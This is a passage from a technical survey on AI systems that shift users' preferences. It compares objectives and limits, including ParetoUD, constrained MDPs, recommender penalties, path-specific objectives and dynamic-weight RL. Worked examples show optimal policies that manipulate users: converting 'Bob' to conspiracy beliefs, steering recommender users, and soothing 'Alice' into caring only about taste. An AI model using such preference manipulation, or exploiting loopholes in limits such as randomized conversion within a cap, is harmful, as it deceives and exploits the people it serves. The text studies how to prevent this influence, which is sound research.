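The test also favours whichever action counts as doing nothing. Suppose Bob's feed already shows conspiracy content, so that the default is the action previously labelled influence. Converted Bob loses 200 points for every step without a conspiracy, so he rejects any policy that shows fewer of them, and the only UD policy is to show them constantly. The rewards haven't changed, only the label on one action. In the news example, the trusting reader prefers clickbait and the disillusioned reader prefers ordinary news, so the only policy both accept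 is whichever of these is the default. The choice of news as the default is somewhat arbitrary, but it determines the result under ParetoUD.

For a highly useful system, the test may instead be too weak. Suppose the system can do Bob a favour worth 300 points to each Bob. Over ten steps, original Bob's total with the favour and $n$ steps of influence is $400 - 110n$. Inaction gives him 100, so he accepts up to two full steps of conspiracy content. He would prefer the favour without influence, but converted Bob prefers it with influence, so neither policy dominates the other and both are ParetoUD. Carroll and colleagues say that the method guarantees no harm to any self. That is true relative to a world without the system, but the method still allows an assistant to influence a person in one area if it benefits them enough in another.

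### Choosing from what is left

ParetoUD often leaves several policies, and Carroll and colleagues choose among them arbitrarily. They suggest that future work could use rules from social choice to divide the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. Most such rules would require the comparisons between selves that the front avoids. Carroll and colleagues also made preliminary attempts to use these rules as objectives in their own right, but found no clear improvement in the resulting influence.

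Hayes and colleagues would show the front to the decision maker, which might be a government if the problem is managing a reservoir. When the objectives are one person's selves, the decision maker is one of those selves. Original Bob would choose constant inaction from his front and converted Bob would choose constant influence, so Bob's choice depends on when he is asked. Taylor's case is easier because the stuck self has no stake in which career Taylor chooses.

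Özer and Wolfert have a more basic worry, that filtering options by dominance may discard the best one before anyone chooses. They made six small design problems, each with two measures of performance and one or two people with preferences about them. They filtered the options by dominance under every combination of "more is better" and "less is better" before applying the people's combined preferences. In some of the problems, the filter discarded the option with the highest combined preference. This can happen when someone wants a middling value, such as a project that finishes neither early nor late. Similarly, if the man who wants to drink two units of water can drink one, two or three, a filter that favours more water keeps only the three-unit option, and a filter that favours less keeps only the one-unit option.

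The six problems show that the loss can happen, but they don't establish how often it does. Their fronts are also over outcomes such as cost or time. If the entries are instead the selves' own totals, and the final choice always favours higher totals, the filter cannot discard the best policy, because any policy that dominated it would be a better choice. If designers replace those totals with measures such as watch time or minutes of exercise, the filter can discard the best policy.

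Real-time reward, used as a final rule, does not always favour higher totals. In the ten-step example where both selves prefer inaction, the front contains only inaction, so the filter removes the policy with the highest real-time reward (185, against 50 for inaction). A defender of real-time reward would consider the removed policy the best one, while someone who thinks the two selves' agreement should decide would consider it a bad one.

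People may also not know what they want from a front until they have explored it. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes an interface in which a language model turns plain-language requests into weights or priorities, runs an optimizer and explains the result. In a trial on past data from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, a user first asked for a balanced way to assign couriers to orders. The user then looked at two extremes, one with 144 minutes of total delivery delay and 381 minutes of travel to pickups, the other with 368 and 286, and asked for solutions in between. The model can misinterpret a request. In a second trial, the user asked three times to minimize delivery delay, and the model used a weighted sum each time. It gave delay strict priority only when the user named that method.

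Ceyhan also cites Korhonen and Wallenius, who reported in 1997, from practical experience and experiments with people, that decision makers went back to options they had rejected and gradually formed preferences they did not have at the start. They often stopped after a few rounds, and their final choice could depend on where they began and which options they saw. ParetoChat's benchmark cannot test for this, because a language model with a fixed, hidden value function played the decision maker.

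If those observations hold for a front over selves, then showing someone the front is an action that can change $\theta$. Taylor could end up in a different career depending on whether an assistant first shows the life of a cook or the life of a teacher, and both choices would be on the front and better than staying stuck.

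## Limiting how far the agent may change preferences

Under ParetoUD, every reachable self can veto the system's influence. A designer can instead limit the amount of influence, regardless of what the selves think of it. This requires choosing a baseline from which to measure change in the person, a measure of distance from it, and a maximum distance.

### Constrained MDPs

In a constrained MDP, the system maximizes reward subject to limits on one or more expected costs. If each step has a cost $C_k$ and $c_k$ is the limit on the total, the problem is

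$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} C_k(s_t,a_t)\right] \le c_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Each cost is in effect another objective, for which the designer sets a ceiling instead of a weight. A ceiling is often easier to choose because its meaning is clear in advance, as in "Converted Bob may exist for at most 9% of the time". Setting a penalty for conversion would take the trial and error that Hayes and colleagues call "semi-blind".

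The usual way to solve such a problem is to work with frequencies instead of policies. Let $z$ be the full state, including $\theta$, and let $x_t(z,a)$ be the probability that at step $t$ the process is in state $z$ and the system takes action $a$. The expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and so is each expected cost. The frequencies can't be negative, those at the first step must match the starting state, and the probability of reaching a state must equal the probability of leaving it:

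$$\sum_{a} x_{t+1}(z',a) = \sum_{z,a} T(z' \mid z,a)\, x_t(z,a).$$

These conditions are all linear, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $z$ at step $t$ with probability $x_t(z,a) / \sum_{a'} x_t(z,a')$, which is the frequency of that state and action divided by the total for the state.

### Holding to the natural course

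The strictest limit allows no influence at all. Carroll and colleagues propose constrained real-time reward, which maximizes real-time reward among the policies that leave the natural reward evolution exactly as it was:

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Their reasoning is that real-time reward becomes a plausible objective once the system can no longer raise it by changing the person.

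This condition applies to whole sequences of selves, and the current state doesn't record which selves came earlier. If the state includes the history $h$, the condition becomes linear. For every possible sequence $\sigma$ of cognitive states, the histories that contain $\sigma$ must have the right total frequency at the last step:

$$\sum_{h \text{ containing } \sigma}\ \sum_a x_{H-1}(h,a) = \mathbb{P}(\sigma \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

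The designer can calculate the number on the right-hand side beforehand from the inaction policy. Over ten steps, 512 sequences begin with original Bob. The one in which he never changes must have probability 1, and the other 511 probability 0. This rules out influence at each of the first nine steps. At the tenth, influence would score −100 instead of 10, so the system leaves him alone throughout and scores 100.

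Carroll and colleagues expect final reward and ParetoUD to be the hardest of their objectives to optimize. Exact matching could also take a lot of computation, because with two selves the number of equations doubles with every step. A condition that matched only the share of each self at each step would take less computation and require no history. But if half of a population would naturally believe for life and the other half never would, a system could meet this condition while making everyone alternate between belief and disbelief, as long as half believed at each step.

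Constrained real-time reward leads to the default behavior in all five examples that Carroll and colleagues use to compare objectives. The system leaves Bob, Derek and Diana alone, shows ordinary news, and doesn't raise the water target. They judge the results for Bob, Derek and the news desirable and those for Diana and the water target roughly desirable, and they rate no other objective higher. But a rule that told the system to do nothing in any situation would be rated the same, so although the examples expose harmful influence, they hardly test whether a system can still be useful.

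The result for the news feed also depends on where the sequence of selves ends. The policy that maximizes real-time reward shows ordinary news until the last step and then clickbait. This policy satisfies the condition as written, because the clickbait disillusions the reader only after that step. Ordinary news throughout is the right answer only if the condition also covers $\theta_H$, the reader's self after the last action.

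With $\theta_H$ included, the condition leaves Taylor stuck, although all three of Taylor's selves would prefer either career. It also prohibits Charlie's therapy chatbot from prolonging his unhealthy patterns of thought or from helping him question them sooner than he would have alone.

A system under this condition can still take many actions that don't affect $\theta$. In the example where it could do Bob a favour worth 300 points to each Bob, under constrained real-time reward it would do the favour and show him no conspiracy content, provided the favour doesn't change his outlook. ParetoUD would let it combine the favour with up to two steps of influence.

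Even exact matching has a loophole, because it compares only probabilities, not individual lives. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Bob makes a friend who believes in conspiracies, and without the system he would come to believe in them only if he made this friend. The system could talk him out of the belief when he has the friend and persuade him of it when he doesn't. Each sequence of selves would be as likely as before, yet the system would have changed Bob's outlook in every case.

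### A 9% limit for Bob

A designer who finds exact matching too strict can allow some departure from the natural course. Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward, but converted Bob may exist for an average of at most 0.9 of the ten steps, or 9%. Each step at which he exists has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0.

Without a limit, constant influence is best. It scores 800, against 100 for inaction, and produces nine steps of converted Bob. To get fewer such steps, the system does best to convert him late and keep him converted until the end. The first act of influence costs 110 points compared with inaction, and each later step as converted Bob gains 90:

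| Steps with converted Bob | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best real-time reward | 100 | 80 | 170 | 440 | 710 | 800 |

A policy without randomness produces a whole number of these steps, so the only number within the limit is zero, and the best such policy is inaction. A random policy can do better. At the first step the system influences Bob with probability 10%. From then on it keeps influencing him if he is converted and leaves him alone if he isn't. Converted Bob then exists for $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ steps on average, exactly the limit, and the expected score is

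$$0.1 \times 800 + 0.9 \times 100 = 170.$$

The optimum is a small chance of complete conversion rather than a milder influence on everyone, because the system gains the most from its allowance by using it on the longest conversions. In the table, converting Bob for two steps gains 70 points over inaction, or 35 per step, while converting him for nine steps gains 700, or about 78 per step.

Randomness of this kind is typical of constrained MDPs. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region of permitted frequencies. Without cost limits, every corner corresponds to a policy that never randomizes. A limit cuts through the region and creates new corners on the edges between old ones, and a policy at a new corner mixes the two policies at the ends of its edge. The timing of the random choice also affects the expected score. If the system independently chose at each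 step whether to influence Bob, with a 10% probability of doing so, it would still meet the limit, but its expected score would be about −81, because Bob would keep switching between selves who object to what comes next.

A company with a million users like Bob could follow the best policy by turning 100,000 of them into conspiracy theorists for nine tenths of the run and leaving the rest alone. The average would be within the 9% limit, but no individual user's time as a conspiracy theorist would be close to that average. The distinction between SER and ESR applies to limits as well as to scoring random outcomes. If the 9% limit had to hold in every run, the system could never convert anyone. A limit of 20% in every run would let it convert each Bob for the last two steps, also for a score of 170.

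Real-time reward still favours conversion, so the best policy uses the whole 9% limit. If the designer allows some tolerance for accidents, the policy uses it for deliberate influence. Original Bob would not approve, because his expected total over all ten steps is $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1000 = -10$, compared with 100 if the system did nothing.

### The price of a converted step

Instead of a limit, a designer could charge the system a price $\lambda$ for each step at which converted Bob exists. The two approaches meet in the Lagrangian

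$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - c),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected reward, $C(\pi)$ the expected cost and $c$ the limit. The price $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier.

After subtracting the penalty, constant influence earns $800 - 9\lambda$ and inaction earns 100. These are equal when $\lambda = 700/9$, or about 78 per converted step. With any smaller penalty the system converts Bob completely, and with any larger one it leaves him alone. At exactly 700/9, the two policies and every lottery between them earn the same, so the penalty does not favor a 10% chance of conversion over a 60% chance. Only the limit selects the 10% lottery. Weighted sums of the two Bobs' totals had the same defect.

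The multiplier is still informative. It measures how much the score would rise if the designer relaxed the limit, in this case by about 7.8 points for each extra tenth of a converted step. It also provides a proof that 170 is the best possible score. For any price that isn't negative, a policy within the limit has an $L$ at least as high as its reward, so the highest value of $L$ is an upper bound on what such a policy can earn. In Bob's case, near the critical price, that bound is

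$$\max(100,\ 800 - 9\lambda) + 0.9\lambda,$$

and at $\lambda = 700/9$ it is 170, which the lottery attains.

Many learning algorithms for constrained problems search for the multiplier during training by raising it while the constrained quantity is over its limit and lowering it while the quantity is under. For Bob, the policy would swing between constant influence and inaction as the multiplier passed 78. The average over many rounds of training could satisfy the limit even if the last policy did not, so the developers would have to keep both policies and choose between them at random.

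Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit keeps its effect when the rewards are rescaled. If converted Bob's rewards are multiplied by ten, the penalty needed to prevent conversion rises to about 978 per converted step, so a penalty of 100, which used to be enough, no longer works. The limit still allows only a 10% chance of conversion. This matters because choice data don't determine the scale of the rewards. However, the designer still has to decide when one self has become another and how many steps as the new self are too many.

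### Penalties in a simulated recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known test of a penalty on preference change. In its simulation, a recommender shows each user a selection of items, the user picks one, and their preferences then shift. A vector $u_t$ represents the user's preferences at step $t$. The user's engagement with an item $x_t$ is $u_t^{\top} x_t$, which is high when the item matches those preferences.

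The study uses two baselines, which it calls "safe shifts". One is the user's initial preferences, held fixed. The other is the course that the preferences would take if the recommender chose at random, as an approximation to having no recommender. The distance from a baseline is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[u_t^{\top} x_t - (u_t^{\text{safe}})^{\top} x_t\right].$$

It compares how much the user values the chosen items with how much the user would have valued them under the baseline preferences. A user who now loves videos they would once have hated is therefore far from the baseline.

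The method's objective, engagement minus penalties for distance, is mathematically a weighted sum over selves. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement leaves one third of engagement plus one third of the score under each baseline. The experiment used these equal weights, so in DR-MDP terms the recommender maximized the sum of real-time reward, initial reward and natural-shifts reward.

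The simulated users followed an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold. The researchers also made users more predictable in some parts of the preference space, so that a far-sighted recommender would gain by steering people there. They trained one far-sighted recommender with reinforcement learning (RL) and one myopic recommender, each with and without the penalty. Averages over 1,000 simulated users, for ten steps each, were:

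| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one small region, with choices that their initial selves would have valued slightly below zero on average. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to both baselines. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is less impressive than it looks because the penalized recommender was trained on that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%. The study calls this loss slight, but it left the far-sighted recommender with less engagement than the myopic one had without any penalty.

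The distance from the initial preferences can also be negative, as it is for the penalized RL recommender, whose score by initial preferences (6.21) is higher than its engagement (5.28). The penalty therefore rewarded the recommender not only for keeping the two selves close together but also for serving the user's earlier self better than the present one. According to the study, closeness to the initial preferences should not be optimized alone, because the system would then try to keep people as they are.

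A real platform cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer how preferences evolve from 7,500 sequences of past recommendations and choices, and validated it on another 2,500. They had to assume a known rule for how people choose items given their preferences. When they used the network both to train the recommenders and to evaluate them, the penalized recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one.

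A limit, however, requires accurate distances as well as a correct ranking. For the RL recommender without a penalty, the true distance from the natural course was $7.49 - (-1.09) = 8.58$. The network estimated the same two scores as 5.58 and 2.05, a distance of 3.53. With a threshold of 4, this recommender would have passed even though its true distance was more than twice the limit.

### Removing the incentive

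The recommender in that study changed its users' preferences because doing so increased its reward. An alternative is to leave the amount of change unlimited but ensure that the system gains no reward from it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the state into a robust part and a "delicate" part. Delicate state, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. They train the system on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state.

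To evaluate an action, the system calculates the return it would get if it took that action but the delicate state developed as it would have after some default action. In their notation, the value of action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the system expects to follow later and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state that would follow the default action $\bar a$. Whatever the action would really do to the person's preferences, it can't change this number by that route.

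The designer has to supply the default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a trustworthy policy and see how the delicate state develops under it. If this is too difficult, they suggest using a rule for how the state usually develops or holding it at its current value. All three remove the incentive, but they can lead to different policies.

In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. Taking the long path gives a reward of 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path gives 10, so an ordinary agent pushes the person. If the person's position is treated as delicate state, the agent evaluates the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent uses the short path, because doing so can't then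 count as exploiting a push. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage.

This approach is less attractive when the delicate state is Bob's outlook. With inaction as the default, a system that starts with original Bob evaluates each action as if he will stay that way, and leaves him alone. But suppose he becomes converted Bob by accident. At the current step, converted Bob values influence at 100 and inaction at −100, and the objective treats his later outlook as unaffected by the system's choice. The system therefore shows him conspiracy content, which keeps him converted. It makes the same calculation at each later step, so he stays converted indefinitely, even though the system has no incentive to keep him that way.

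Side effects also appeared in Farquhar and colleagues' larger experiment, which used an existing simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users in the simulation grow more interested in whatever topics the recommender shows them. The experiment treated these interests as delicate but let the recommender earn users' loyalty with good recommendations. All three versions of the objective slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and the version using a simulated default policy did slightly better than the other two.

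None of them stopped the drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they like, and in this simulation that strengthens their liking whether or not the recommender gains from it. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions, but they consider proving stability an open problem.

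Even a completely random recommender, which has no aim, caused some drift in their simulation. This complicates the penalty in the recommender study by Carroll and colleagues, which uses random recommendations to define the natural course of a user's preferences.

Path-specific objectives are also hard to check against real data. Experiments generally can't measure the quantity the system maximizes, except for effects within a single step. That quantity depends on what would happen if the system took one action while the person's preferences developed as if it had taken another, which no real user experiences. Designers therefore have to rely on a simulation and on assumptions about how its parts depend on one another.

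### Limits on coherence, endorsement and belief

The approaches so far treat every change of preference alike, apart from its size or the system's motive. Kanwal and Tran propose several limits that depend on the kind of change. Their system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole course of events $\tau$, subject to constraints that they call meta-preferences. Four of these have a formula:

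| Meta-preference | Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ | Conflict between layers of preference, such as passing wants and lasting values |
| Reflective endorsement | $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ | The final self's dissatisfaction with what happened |
| Bounded influence | $\sum_t \Delta_\theta(t) \le B$ and $\Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$ for every $t$ | Distance from the preferences that a baseline policy would produce |
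| Epistemic integrity | $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$ for every relevant belief | Growth of factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences |

The fifth, empowerment under uncertainty, is that a system unsure what someone wants should keep that person's options open. Kanwal and Tran give no inequality for it. They mention a standard measure of empowerment, the strength of the link between someone's actions and later outcomes, but set no minimum.

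**Bounded influence** is the most similar to the limit for Bob. Kanwal and Tran define $\Delta_\theta(t)$ as the distance between the average preference state under the system's policy and the average under the baseline policy. If original Bob counts as 0 and converted Bob as 1, the 10% lottery gives a distance of 0.1 at each step after the first, for a total of 0.9. The lottery therefore passes with a per-step limit of $\delta_{\max} = 0.1$ and a total limit of $B = 0.9$, just as it passed the expected-cost limit.

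Averages can also hide much larger changes. Suppose users' political views lie on a scale from −1 to 1, and everyone would stay at 0 under the baseline. A system that pushes half of them to each extreme leaves the average at 0, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing whole distributions would detect this change. Kanwal and Tran suggest distances between distributions for the case where each preference state is itself a distribution, but their formula still averages over people's states first.

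They intend the bound $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap at each step. It therefore permits a sudden jump to just below $\delta_{\max}$ but rules out a slow drift that eventually exceeds it. Limiting speed would require bounding how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

**Reflective endorsement** lets the final self judge, as final reward does, and has the same weakness. If the system converts Bob and then shows him conspiracies at every step, converted Bob's only complaint is that it didn't start doing so sooner. Original Bob is equally content if the system shows him no conspiracies. The condition can therefore allow both policies, depending on the limit $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ on retrospective dissatisfaction. Its implicit baseline is whatever "readily available revision" of events the final self might have preferred,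 and Kanwal and Tran leave open how to identify it.

**Inner coherence** has no baseline. It limits a person's total conflict, not just the conflict that the system adds, so if someone's conflict would exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ under every policy, no policy is permissible, not even inaction. The measure may also favour a thorough conversion over a partial one, because a convert whose wants, goals and values all agree has little inner conflict, while someone who has begun to doubt has a lot. Charlie would probably go through a period of such conflict when he started to question his unhealthy patterns of thought.

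**Epistemic integrity** can separate two cases that the DR-MDP could not. Bob's and Diana's examples have identical rewards and transitions, but only the system that converts Bob makes its user believe false things. With beliefs as a separate variable, this condition would forbid converting Bob but allow nudging Diana to exercise. To apply it, someone has to decide which beliefs are factual and have reliable evidence about them. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where such evidence is scarce.

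The condition compares a person's errors with their own errors one step earlier. If Bob's friends are misleading him, his errors will grow even if the system does nothing, so inaction also violates the condition. Comparing his errors with those he would have had without the system would avoid this problem, but it would also allow the system to do nothing while he was misled.

Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their five meta-preferences are the only correct ones, and they leave open the choice of distances, thresholds and baseline policy. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting, and could be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's current course is harmful, as in addiction. A limit on departures from that course would restrict a system that tries to help the person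 recover as much as one that tries to convert Bob.

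## Preference change as new weights on fixed features

Most multi-objective reinforcement learning describes a change of mind more simply than the DR-MDP does. The objectives are features of outcomes, such as speed, safety and cost, and they stay the same. Only the importance that the person gives to each feature changes. If $\phi$ lists the features of a step and $w_\theta$ lists the weights that a self gives them, that self's reward function is the weighted sum

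$$R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = w_\theta \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

A self is then a weight vector. The cooking game has this form, with weights of 25, $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ on dishes, onions and plates. Those three features cover every possible $\theta$, so they can replace the 1,024 entries of the all-steps vector. A modeller can force any finite list of selves into this form by making each self's reward function a feature, but that gains nothing. The model is useful when a few features describe many selves, including ones the modeller didn't list.

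### Preparing for selves nobody has met

Suppose Alice's assistant orders her dinner every night. Each meal earns points for health and for taste, and Alice's two weights sum to 1:

| | Health | Taste | Best when Alice's weight on health is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 0 | above 0.8 |
| Stew | 4 | 4 | between 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Burger | 0 | 8 | below 0.5 |

The three meals form a coverage set, so for any weights, one of them is best. If Alice's weight on health falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the assistant switches from salad to stew. It can do this even if it has never encountered a weight of 0.6 before.

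In a longer problem, each row of the table becomes a policy's expected total of each feature:

$$\psi^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\right].$$

Researchers who study how agents transfer skills between tasks call these totals successor features. To score a policy for a new self, the agent only has to compute $\psi^\pi \cdot w$. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, showed that learning the totals is equivalent to solving a MOMDP whose user has linear preferences. They also proved that an agent with a convex coverage set of policies can act optimally for any new weights without further training.

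An incomplete set still helps. For each available action, the agent works out the best score it could get by taking that action and then following one of its stored policies, and it takes the action with the highest score. This does at least as well as the best stored policy and can do better. In a grid world where a submarine trades treasure against time, three stored policies were enough to reproduce the whole coverage set. In general the loss for any self is at most

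$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,d,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector and $d$ is the largest distance from any weight vector to the nearest one the agent has trained for. Alegre and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm whose weights on four targets changed at random every 10,000 steps. Their agent always did as well as the competing methods or better, while a standard learner that had to readjust after each change struggled.

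Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem of changing weights to Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), whose algorithm stores the old policy when the weights change and resumes learning from whichever stored policy scores best under the new ones. Abels and colleagues instead trained one neural network that takes the weights as an input. In their test problem, Minecart, a cart mines and sells two ores and burns fuel, and the weights act as prices. The possible weights fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy. If fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing.

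Agents of this kind can change their behavior during a run. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), a game-playing agent began with equal weights on dropping pieces quickly and making combinations. Halfway through, the researchers moved all the weight to rotating pieces, and after a short lag the agent rotated them far more often. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) reports similar switches in a walking humanoid robot, without instability. So *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) goes too far in stating that standard multi-objective methods break when the weights shift during use, though it is right that they assume a fixed set of objectives.

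Preparing policies in advance is most useful when a bad transition is expensive. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a submarine can take more than ten years to build and successive governments have different priorities. A system with only one policy would perform poorly while it adapted to each new government, whereas a system with a prepared set could switch at once. But cancelled orders and retraining also cost money, so the best policy for the new weights depends on which projects the last government left unfinished.

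### Reading the weights from a reaction

The system still has to find out when the user's weights have changed. Hayes and colleagues leave this to the user, who reviews the chosen policy and selects another if necessary. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the system review the policy instead. The system starts with a default policy, watches the user's face or listens to their tone after each interaction, and picks a new policy from its prepared set without changing the policies themselves.

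One version of their update for the weight on feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\hat\zeta\,(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}) - \tau_i,$$

where $\hat\zeta$ is the strength of the reaction, negative for displeasure, $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\tau_i$ is a threshold. Suppose Alice frowns at a salad, so that $\hat\zeta = -1$, and her ideal meal would score 4 on both features. Taste fell short by 4, so its weight rises by $4\alpha_i$ before the threshold. Health was 1 above the ideal, so its weight falls by $\alpha_i$. The system can then recalculate which policy is best, or it can move one step along the Pareto front, from salad to stew, and wait for the next reaction. Small steps may feel steadier to the user but are slow to catch up with a large change of mind.

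Learning from users' reactions spares them from filling in ratings, and the system can keep a separate profile for each member of a household. Harland and colleagues propose this approach without experiments and acknowledge its weaknesses. The system corrects itself only after it has displeased someone, and may then need to explain its mistake or make up for it. It also depends on a model that can identify what caused a reaction such as a frown.

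The same formula can cause a problem when the user is pleased. If Alice smiles at a burger, $\hat\zeta$ is positive and health is 4 below the ideal, so the weight on health falls. This update is correct if she has stopped caring about health, but if the assistant has just talked her out of worrying about it, the assistant itself produced the evidence for the update.

### Dynamic Preference Inference

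*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), in which the agent infers the right weights from recent events, without ever observing them or using reactions. In the paper's opening example, someone queuing for food cares most about fairness at first, but cuts in as time runs out and energy matters more.

At each step, the agent does the following:

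1. A recurrent neural network reads the last few observations (three in the main experiments) and outputs a probability distribution over weight vectors.
2. The agent draws eight candidate weight vectors from that distribution.
3. It predicts its return vector under each candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted total, $\hat w = \arg\max_k\, w^{(k)} \cdot V(s, w^{(k)})$.
4. It acts on a policy that takes $\hat w$ as an input.

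Reinforcement learning improves the policy using the reward weighted by $\hat w$. The inference network learns to favour weights that yield high returns, while a penalty pulls it towards roughly equal weights. Cao and colleagues warn that maximizing the weighted return alone could make the weights oscillate or let the agent exploit temporary fluctuations. They therefore add two terms. One aligns the weights with the direction of the return vector, which discourages putting weight on objectives that are currently out of reach. The other keeps the network's prediction close to the chosen candidate. Removing the penalty or either term made the agent recover less well after a sudden change.

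They tested DPI in three simulations. In Queue, the agent waits or cuts ahead, with separate rewards for progress, time, fairness, energy and meeting a deadline. New arrivals, slower service or a loss of energy can upset its plans. In Maze, it has to reach a goal while the deadline may shrink by 30%, new hazards may appear or the energy cost of a step may double. The third simulation is a running robot with similar shocks. The percentages below are the share of runs in which the agent got the food or reached the goal:

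| Agent | Source of its weights | Queue | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 17% | 0% |
| Fixed | Constant, with emphasis on finishing the task | 10% | 1% |
| Random switching | Chance | 11% | 0% |
| Heuristic | Hand-made schedule for each type of event | 10% | 0% |
| Envelope | Rules that supply weights after each event | 25% | 0% |
| DPI | Inferred from recent observations | 40% | 59% |
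| Success only | None; its one reward is for success | 47% | 61% |
| Dense Oracle | Rules with direct access to events, time and energy | 49% | 63% |

With the running robot, DPI succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 53% for the rule-based weights and almost 100% for the oracle.

DPI clearly beats fixed weights and crude schedules. The "success only" agent, which infers no preferences, succeeds more often than DPI in both simulations, but its average returns are poor (−5.6 in Queue and −15.3 in Maze, compared with 10.3 and 30.2 for DPI). Another agent, trained on the fixed weights that the evaluation used, has higher average returns than DPI but almost never succeeds. DPI does reasonably well on both success rate and average return.

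These simulations also have no user. The weights belong to the agent, which adjusts them to complete a task the designers chose. The designers can check the result against that task, and nothing the agent does changes this standard. If the weights belong to Alice, the only standard available is her own changing opinion.

### When the agent can move the weights

A mine cart cannot move the price of ore, but an assistant can move Alice's weights. Suppose she starts with a weight of 0.9 on health. With each dinner the assistant may send a soothing message, which lowers that weight by 0.1 from the next dinner on, or an encouraging one, which raises it by 0.1 up to a maximum of 1. The assistant scores each dinner by the weights Alice has when she eats it, so it is maximizing real-time reward. For ten dinners, the best it can do with each kind of message is:

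| | Alice's final weight on health | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.9 | 45.0 |
| Encouraging messages | 1.0 | 49.5 |
| Soothing messages | 0 | 52.5 |

The assistant soothes Alice until she cares only about taste, and by the last five dinners it is ordering burgers. By her original weights, its ten dinners are worth 24.5 instead of 45. With only eight dinners, encouragement would be best, because the extreme it leads to is closer to her original weights.

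Both kinds of message score higher than silence, for a reason that isn't specific to these numbers. For each fixed policy, the score is a linear function of the weights. The best available score is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex and is highest at a corner, where one feature has all the weight. An agent that could choose someone's weights freely would make that person care about only one feature, whichever it could deliver in the greatest quantity. Here that is taste, at 8 points a meal, against 5 for health.

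The corner an assistant chooses can depend on the units. Suppose the designers count health in half-points, so that a salad scores 10, and adjust Alice's weights to keep her ranking of meals the same. The health corner now has the higher score, so an assistant free to choose her weights would make her care only about health instead. Alegre and colleagues let the weights sum to 1 because the scale of a reward function doesn't affect which policy is best. But scale does matter once an agent compares scores across selves, as with the two Bobs.

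Carroll and colleagues used this model of preferences in their recommender simulation. They give two reasons why a real system might gain by moving the weights. First, more content may exist for some tastes than for others. Second, a strong taste for one kind of content can produce more engagement than a neutral one, which pulls the weights towards a corner.

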